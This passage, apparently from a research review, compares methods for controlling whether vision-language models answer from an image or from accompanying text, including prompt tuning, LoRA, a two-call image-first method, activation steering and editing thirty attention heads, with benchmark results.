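| Prompt tuning | 4,096–5,120 | 74.2% | 63.0% | 68.3% | 96.8% |
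| New words | 4,096–5,120 | 80.0% | 66.4% | 73.3% | 91.7% |
| LoRA | 22–60 million | 91.1% | 80.0% | 86.9% | 99.9% |

The new words beat prompt tuning on image requests only because prompt tuning got just 5% of the answers right for one model on one dataset. Without that case, both methods pass FLIP about 69% of the time. The plain instruction is also at a disadvantage because the other methods were trained on the same kinds of task. On colours, objects and other values absent from training, LoRA's FLIP score fell to 70.6%, while the new words held at 65.7%.

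The paired loss seems to matter for control over pictures. In the two models where Dassen and colleagues checked this, training on the two versions of each item separately improved control over captions but not pictures. The paired loss improved both, but it lengthened training on one dataset from about 0.7 hours to between 3.5 and 7.5 hours on a single GPU.

Real scenes were much harder. On frames from news videos, Qwen3.5-4B with the new word passed FLIP for images 20.2% of the time. Cropping each frame to the evidence that human annotators had marked as relevant raised the score to 48.6%. So part of the problem was finding the evidence, and choosing which input the model follows can't fix that.

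### Failing to see or failing to use

In *Seeing or Knowing?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether models perceive the visual evidence that they ignore. They trained a separate network to reconstruct the picture from the model's last-layer vectors at the image positions. The network was trained only on ordinary photographs, so nothing in its training would lead it to invent oddities.

They then used pictures of animals with the wrong number of legs, and three models scored close to zero on them. Human annotators found the wrong number of legs in 93–98% of the redrawn pictures. Li and colleagues conclude that the models perceived the evidence but failed to use it.

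The experiment shows that the encoder kept the extra leg. But a redrawn picture can contain five legs without the model having counted them. The model could therefore have failed at counting, the step between receiving the shapes and using the number.

To test whether instructions control how a model uses an image, Li and colleagues collected 3,049 pictures that contradict common knowledge, such as the Eiffel Tower surrounded by desert. They asked each question twice, first with "Consider only the image" and then with "Ignore the image". An item counted only if the model favoured the picture's answer the first time and the usual answer the second time.

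Six open models managed this on 14.7% of the items on average. Guessing at random between the two answers would give 25%, but a model that ignores the instruction scores zero, because it favours the same answer both times. The published averages imply that the models did this on most items, favouring the usual answer on about 54% and the picture's answer on about 31%.

When a sentence replaced the picture, the score rose to 43.4%. The models were equally good at ignoring either form of evidence (about 69%), but followed the sentence 73.9% of the time and the picture 45.7%. Li and colleagues acknowledge that some of that gap comes from the sentence stating the answer outright.

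Further training on one category of question raised the average score for pictures to 52.7%. Questions about counts and weights improved least, so some of the remaining failures may be in working out the answer rather than in choosing the source. Pointing out the evidence doesn't always help. When Dai and colleagues marked what each ambiguous question could refer to in the picture, Gemini improved greatly, but the other four models barely improved.

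### What a prompt can select within a picture

Users may also want the model to rely on one part or property of an image. In *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting*, Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues (2026) combined pictures of different objects into one image, for example with one object in the left half and another in the right. They built seven such conflicts and had the model choose from 16 object names. For four models, they also searched automatically for the prompt that best directed the model to each cue.

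The table shows how often the models chose the requested cue, as a share of the answers that named any object in the picture. It also gives the best accuracy of a probe for the objects, and the results of a method that bypasses the prompt:

| Conflict | Best prompts (four models) | Best probe accuracy | Learned image tokens (two models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left or right, top or bottom | 99.8–100% | 96–99% | 98.5–100% |
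| Object or printed word | 96.5–99.6% | 96–99% | 97.7–99.6% |
| Foreground or background | 53.5–75.7% | 86% | 96.9–99.3% |
| Coarse shapes or fine detail | 47.9–67.5% | 72% | 87.4–99.3% |
| Red, green or blue channel | 12.9–64.0% | 49% | 17.0–86.2% |
| Amplitude, against phase | 0.2–3.5% | 62% | 0.1–0.8% |

For the last row, images of two objects are split into waves, and each test picture combines the strengths (amplitude) of one object's waves with the positions (phase) of the other's. People chose the phase object 97.4% of the time without being told which to look for, so the models' failure to report the amplitude object is hardly a defect.

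Gavrikov and colleagues attribute the limits of prompting to the language model's difficulty in reading some information from the image. The probe results broadly fit this explanation, except for foreground and background objects. A probe could identify these with up to 86% accuracy, yet Gemma-4-E4B still chose the foreground object only 55% of the time when asked for it. The model may not have connected the word "foreground" with what it had encoded.

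Showing the model five worked examples almost never helped. When the examples always followed the printed word, this rule appeared in 74–100% of the models' explanations, but they chose the word in only 3–35% of cases. The learned image tokens, which are 32 trained vectors that enter the image encoder alongside the picture, with a separate set for each cue, worked much better. With them, Qwen3.5-9B chose the background 97.3% of the time, compared with 63.2% with the best prompt. The tokens control the model's bias, since they push it towards the same cue in every picture.

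### Better weighing or a different bias?

If a remedy for conflicts between image and text improves how the model weighs evidence, the model should more often follow whichever source is better. If the remedy only shifts the model's bias toward one source, it will correct errors in one direction and cause them in the other. *The Illusion of Grounding* (2026) offers a suitable standard for comparison, an ideal observer that adds the evidence as in the formula for text and images. Most tests of remedies can't distinguish better weighing from a shifted bias because they fix in advance which source is correct.

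### Answering from the image first

*Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?* (Lai and Huang, 2026) withholds the text until the model has described the image. In the first call, the model gets the image and the question, and writes a report with a confidence score. In the second, it gets the question, its report and the text, and writes the final answer. The prompt tells it to prefer the report in a conflict if the confidence is above 0.7, and allows it to rely on the text if the confidence is below 0.4.

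They tested this on 499 pictures that defy common sense, each with a false text that supported the usual answer. The first column already includes an instruction to prioritise the image:

| Model | Image and text together | Stronger instruction to trust the image | Two calls, text visible in both | Two calls, text only in the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 7.9% | 50.5% | 63.7% | 84.2% |
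| Gemini 2.5 | 66.7% | 80.8% | 81.8% | 86.4% |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 41.7% | 62.3% | 75.6% | 80.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 52.3% | 71.3% | 71.7% | 79.9% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 49.3% | 68.3% | 64.0% | 58.8% |
| Qwen3-Instruct | 77.8% | 76.0% | 64.5% | 68.0% |

Hiding the text from the first call accounts for 20.5 points of GPT-5.1's gain. It made Kimi-K2.5 do worse, and Qwen3-Instruct did best with everything in one call. GPT-5.1 also did well with only one call, scoring 73.5% when asked to list the visual and textual evidence separately. The two-call method takes about 1.5 times as long as a normal answer.

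These figures are hard to interpret because many of the questions are about what is usual, yet the test counts the picture's answer as correct. When asked which utensil people typically use to eat soup, a model had to answer "fork" because the picture showed one. That answer would be an error by the standard of the questions about "most strawberries", where the model should rely on stored knowledge.

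GPT-5.1 scored only 26.3% with no text, and 17.8% with text that described the picture accurately. Protection from false text can therefore explain only about 18 points of its 76-point gain. Much of the rest probably comes from getting the model to treat the question as one about the picture.

The gain also depends on which model wrote the false text. Gemini 3 Flash wrote the original texts. When GPT-4o wrote new ones for 100 of the pictures, GPT-5.1 scored 68% in a single call and 85% with the two-call method. The other three models tested did better in a single call.

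With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the confidence rule mostly favours the image, though in principle it could make a model weigh its sources by reliability. In a simulation, moving a confidence cut-off anywhere between 0 and 0.85 hardly changed accuracy, because nearly all the model's reported scores were high. The test always counts the image's answer as correct, so it would not detect errors caused by favouring the image.

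### Steering internal activity

Zhang and colleagues used activation steering. They ran each question twice, once with an instruction to answer from the text and once with an instruction to answer from the image, and recorded the vector at the last position in one layer each time. The average difference between the two vectors gives a direction from image to text. They scaled this direction to roughly the length of the model's own vectors, then added it at every position in that layer to favour the text, or subtracted it to favour the image.

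On the MC² benchmark, steering raised the share of replies that followed the photograph from 15.3% to 48.1% for Qwen2-VL-7B, compared with 32.3% for a plain instruction. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, steering raised the share that followed the text from 35.4% to 63.6%, and four worked examples did almost as well, at 61.1%. Across four models, steering beat the best prompting method by 2.5 to 13.9 points.

Steering towards the image also raised Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy on questions with misleading text from 6.0% to 18.4%, which is still too low to be reliable. Steering too strongly produces repetitive, meaningless text.

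This changes the model's bias, because the model gets the same push whether the photograph is sharp or blurred. It may improve accuracy when the original bias was wrong for the task, but it doesn't give the model a new way to tell which source is better.

### Redirecting thirty attention heads

Pan and colleagues adjusted only a few attention heads and did no training. To choose the heads, they used activation patching on ten conflicts, copying in each head's output from an image-only run and a text-only run. They selected the 30 heads, out of more than 1,000, that moved the answer most consistently towards whichever input the copied output came from. To favour the image, they then raised these heads' attention scores for image tokens and lowered them for text tokens.

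They compared this with other methods on MC², using Qwen3-VL-8B:

| Method | Follows the photograph when asked to | Follows the text when asked to |
|---|---|---|
| No control | 47.3% | 42.2% |
| Plain instruction | 61.1% | 64.6% |
| Zhang and colleagues' steering | 60.0% | 61.1% |
| Thirty heads | 79.5% | 86.8% |
| Other input removed | 85.4% | 87.9% |

Random heads had almost no effect, so the choice of heads matters. The comparison with Zhang and colleagues' method is less reliable, because Pan and colleagues ran that method at a quarter of its usual strength on this model to keep the output stable. At full strength on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, it nearly matched the thirty heads when steering towards text (79.5% against 80.6%). But on another benchmark, steering that model towards text lowered its rate of giving the text's answer from 46.7% to 27.4%, probably because the steering damaged its answers.

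The thirty-head method works more like a switch than a change in weighting. For the strongest head, it adds 30 to the scores of one input and subtracts 30 from those of the other. Attention depends on the exponential of these scores, so the second input's share relative to the first shrinks by a factor of e^60^, and that head effectively stops attending to it. Other heads still attend to it, which may be why removing the input altogether works slightly better.

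Removing an input can lower accuracy when the two inputs agree. Qwen3-VL-8B got 94.5% right with a photograph and a text that supported it, compared with 85.4% from the photograph alone. Pan and colleagues therefore built an adaptive version that compares the model's predictions from each input alone and steers strongly only when they differ. This takes two extra runs per question. On the examples used to set its threshold, it recognised 83% of conflicts and 74% of agreements. When the inputs agreed, it kept most of the benefit of having both. The user still has to say which input to trust, because the adaptive version only decides when to apply the bias.
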